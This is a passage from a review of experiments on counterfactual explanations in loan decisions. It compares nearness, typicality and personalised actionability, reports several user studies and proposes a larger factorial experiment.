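| Getting a different decision | Changes this person can make in the time available | Treating a small change as an easy one | Whether the person gets approved, how soon and at what cost | Experiments on personal difficulty and hidden obstacles, inference for knock-on effects |
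| Contesting a decision | Changing only the disputed fact | Leaving out facts nobody can change, or altering other facts to make the case typical | Whether people challenge bad decisions and accept sound ones | Inference |

The best evidence for using small changes to show how a model behaves comes from the alien-feeding game. Players did better with explanations that made small changes, but they were no better at naming the plants that mattered. The case for small changes therefore also rests on an inference that people can more easily tell which fact made the difference when fewer facts change. If a counterfactual raises the nurse's income and savings and lengthens her employment record, she can't tell whether one of these changes would have been enough. Adding typical details can also hide a model's faults, as the comparison of realism with faithfulness showed.

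A test of understanding should include decisions that people wouldn't expect, because people can make many correct predictions from prior knowledge alone, as they did with SafeLimit.

For someone who wants a different decision, personal actionability has the strongest experimental support. Choudhury and colleagues could predict most of their participants' choices from how hard each person found each change, and Upadhyay and colleagues showed that a small change can take too long for a person's timetable. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, argues that effort is subjective and that designers should include time when calculating it, since actions take time to have their effects. Adding an estimate such as "this usually takes six months" may therefore help applicants. This is an inference, but it is easy to test.

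Typicality can also be useful for this purpose. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* treats the typicality of a new profile as a rough sign that people can attain that profile and that the decision system will handle it reliably. But typicality can only supplement information about what an applicant can do.

To contest her refusal, the nurse may need a counterfactual that changes only her age. A program that only produces typical applicants might also change her savings and years of employment to match those of other 39-year-olds, and she couldn't then tell whether changing her age alone would have reversed the decision. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* similarly distinguishes counterfactuals meant purely as explanations, which may change race or gender, from recommendations for action, which should not.

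If the nurse suspects that the bank has the wrong facts, she needs a counterfactual that mentions a fact she can check, such as a past default. A test of such explanations should include both sound and unsound decisions, because if every decision were unsound, an explanation that made everybody complain would look successful.

A bank that doesn't know why someone wants an explanation could give two, one naming a change the person can make and the other naming the unchangeable fact that counted most against them. This suggestion is also an inference, and the extra information might confuse people or make the advice less persuasive.

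### Asking people what they can change

A bank could learn more about an applicant's options by asking her. *HARE* notes that two people with the same recorded features may prefer very different recourse.

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* divides the answers into hard constraints and preferences. A hard constraint is a feature the person can't act on, so the program removes it from the list of possible actions. A preference is a judgment that one change is harder than another, so the program gives the harder one a higher difficulty score. The program then looks for the set of actions with the lowest total score, using personal difficulty weights much as Choudhury and colleagues did. The actions must lead to approval and a plausible profile once the program accounts for their effects on other features.

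People can supply the weights by ranking the features from easiest to hardest. The weight for a feature with rank s is

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × ((s − 1) / (s_max − 1))^α

where s_max is the person's lowest-placed rank. With four features, weights from 1 to 7 and an α of 1, the weights are 1, 3, 5 and 7. Raising α to 2 gives about 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7, which mainly penalises the hardest change.

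A nurse on a fixed pay scale should mark her income as impossible to change. If she only ranks it as the last thing she would want to change, the program may still recommend that she earn more. Marking something as impossible to change only prevents the program from recommending direct changes to it, so an applicant who marks savings this way may still get a plan that increases them through a higher income.

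The researchers tested the method on artificial loan data modelled on German credit records, with four changeable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They counted a profile as plausible if it was at least as likely, given the data, as the applicant's real one. They compared a program that used the true causal equations, searched exhaustively and rejected any implausible profile with a faster neural network that penalised implausible profiles but could still recommend them.

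| Features each person could change | Exhaustive search: found a successful plan | Neural network: found a successful plan | Neural network: plausible profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 99% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

As people ruled out more features, the exhaustive search failed more often, and the neural network increasingly recommended implausible profiles. The average size of the recommended changes rose only slightly, so anyone looking at that measure alone would have missed the problem.

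Preferences had almost no effect on how often either program succeeded. When people ranked all four features, the share of the neural network's plans that included a person's least preferred change fell from 85% to between 3% and 4%, depending on α. But the share of plausible profiles also fell, from 89% to between 53% and 63%. The researchers describe the trade-offs from preferences as milder than those from hard constraints. This is true of success rates, but plausibility fell more than it did when people ruled out one feature.

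The constraints and preferences were generated at random, so these results show how the programs respond to them, not whether real applicants would benefit. In another simulation, race affected only which features people were likely to be able to change, yet the advice still differed between racial groups in difficulty and plausibility. An analysis that treated everyone as equally able to change every feature would have missed these differences.

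Some applicants may have no successful plan that is both possible and plausible. The bank could then tell them that no change they can make would be enough, instead of recommending one they have already ruled out. None of the experiments reviewed here tested how people react to such a message.

Giving this information also takes effort. Koh, Kim and Jo (2024), in *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization*, built a prototype in which participants, acting as refused loan applicants, could hold some features constant, limit the range of others, or assign weights to show their priorities. Participants preferred stating what could and couldn't change to assigning weights, and found it less demanding. A form could therefore start with a short list of things the applicant can't change, and make ranking priorities optional.

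There is some evidence that people like advice tailored this way. In *GAM Coach*, Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023) designed an interface that helps refused applicants generate plans that reflect their preferences. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* reports that people preferred personalised plans to generic ones. That paper also cites evidence that having a say can by itself make a decision seem fairer. To separate the effect of tailoring from that of having a say, researchers would need a comparison group that answers the same questions but gets advice that ignores the answers.

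### Giving people control over the program

Controlling how a program generates counterfactuals doesn't necessarily help people understand it. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, gave 64 students half an hour to work out how a model classified cases. The features were labelled only A to E, so prior knowledge couldn't help. Only three of the five affected the result.

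Participants in all three groups could ask for sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. For one group, the program always used the same settings. For another, it chose new settings at random each time. The third group used sliders to make the program more or less likely to change a feature, or to exclude that feature completely.

| Measure | Fixed settings | Random settings | Participants' own settings |
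|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| How well people felt they understood (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Giving people control over the settings did not reliably improve their objective understanding or satisfaction. People who used the sliders found the task more mentally demanding than people with fixed settings did, and more frustrating than either of the other groups did. They also explored more cases and counterfactuals than people with fixed settings, but felt they understood the model less well.

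With only about 21 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Scores were also fairly high in every group, which limited how much they could improve. The sliders controlled abstract features, and participants had to guess which settings would be informative. An applicant who tells a bank that she can't work more hours is supplying information the program lacks, and the study doesn't show what happens in that case.

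Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, reported clearer benefits from a program that used people's input. Their participants had to find healthy diets for an alien on three planets, with a limited budget for gathering leaves. Two groups set a range for each plant and received counterfactuals based on those ranges, one group from a program called UFCE and the other from one called DiCE. A control group received no explanations and had no help button. Of the 70 people in the analysis, 20 were in the UFCE group, 26 in the DiCE group and 24 in the control group.

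Both groups with explanations scored higher in the game than the control group and were better at identifying which plants mattered. The UFCE group also scored higher than the DiCE group. But no group received counterfactuals without providing input, so the study can't separate the benefit of giving input from the benefit of getting any counterfactual. Kölmel and colleagues cite the study as evidence that counterfactuals with user feedback work better than those without, although the experiment didn't compare the two.

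| Study | What the comparison group received | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Kölmel and colleagues | Counterfactuals, but no control over the settings | Whether control adds anything to counterfactuals |
| Suffian and colleagues, against the control group | No counterfactuals and no help button | Whether counterfactuals based on input are better than nothing |
| Suffian and colleagues, UFCE against DiCE | Counterfactuals based on input, from another program | Which program works better when both use people's input |

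The evidence that people were more satisfied with UFCE is also weak. When asked whether the suggestions were satisfying, the UFCE group averaged 3.78 out of 5 and the DiCE group 3.41, a difference that could be due to chance. UFCE did significantly better on four of the sixteen survey questions that compared the two programs, including one on how much people had learned about choosing a good diet from the suggestions. None of these differences would remain significant after correcting for all sixteen comparisons.

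### A test that separates nearness, typicality and actionability

The experiments so far have mostly varied several kinds of realism together. To separate their effects, researchers could use one lending model and one set of refused applications, and vary nearness, typicality and actionability independently. This would give eight combinations, and a further group could receive no explanations.

Every counterfactual should change the same number of facts and reach the same score, so that they differ in nearness but not in sparsity or margin of approval. Suppose the model adds 2 points for every £1,000 less debt and 1 point for every £1,000 more income. An applicant who is 10 points short could cut her debt by £5,000 or raise her income by £10,000. Other cases should compare other pairs of facts, so that debt isn't always the smaller change. If the model added 4 points for every £1,000 cut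 from the requested loan, asking for £2,500 less would be a smaller change than cutting debt by £5,000.

Researchers could vary typicality without changing the explanation. Before the main task, half of the participants would study records in which many approved applicants resemble the altered application, and the other half would study records in which few do. The model would follow the same rule in both sets. Participants who receive no explanations would also be split between the two sets, to show whether people learn the rule better from one set than the other.

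An experiment could vary actionability by changing the circumstances participants imagine. Every participant would get the same advice, to earn £10,000 more, but only some would imagine being able to take a better-paid job. The others would have another way to get approved, which the explanation wouldn't mention. Every permitted change should take the same time, so that smaller changes aren't also easier.

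Participants would first rate how satisfying and realistic the explanation seemed. They would then predict the model's decisions on new cases shown without explanations. A week later, they would submit a second application, either following the advice or trying something else, and would be paid if the model approved it. Some participants should skip the ratings, in case rating the explanation changes what people do later.

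If typical counterfactuals got higher ratings but improved neither predictions nor applications, they would be more pleasant but no more useful. If nearness improved predictions and actionability improved only applications, a bank would have good reason to give one explanation for predicting decisions and another for improving applications. To test whether explanations also help people contest decisions, researchers could add cases in which the model penalises applicants for their age, and pay participants for complaining about those decisions but not about sound ones.

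The experiment would need to be much larger than most of those described here. To have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations for one property, it would need about 470 people across the eight combinations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between two effects, such as nearness helping more when a change is actionable, it would need almost 1,900.
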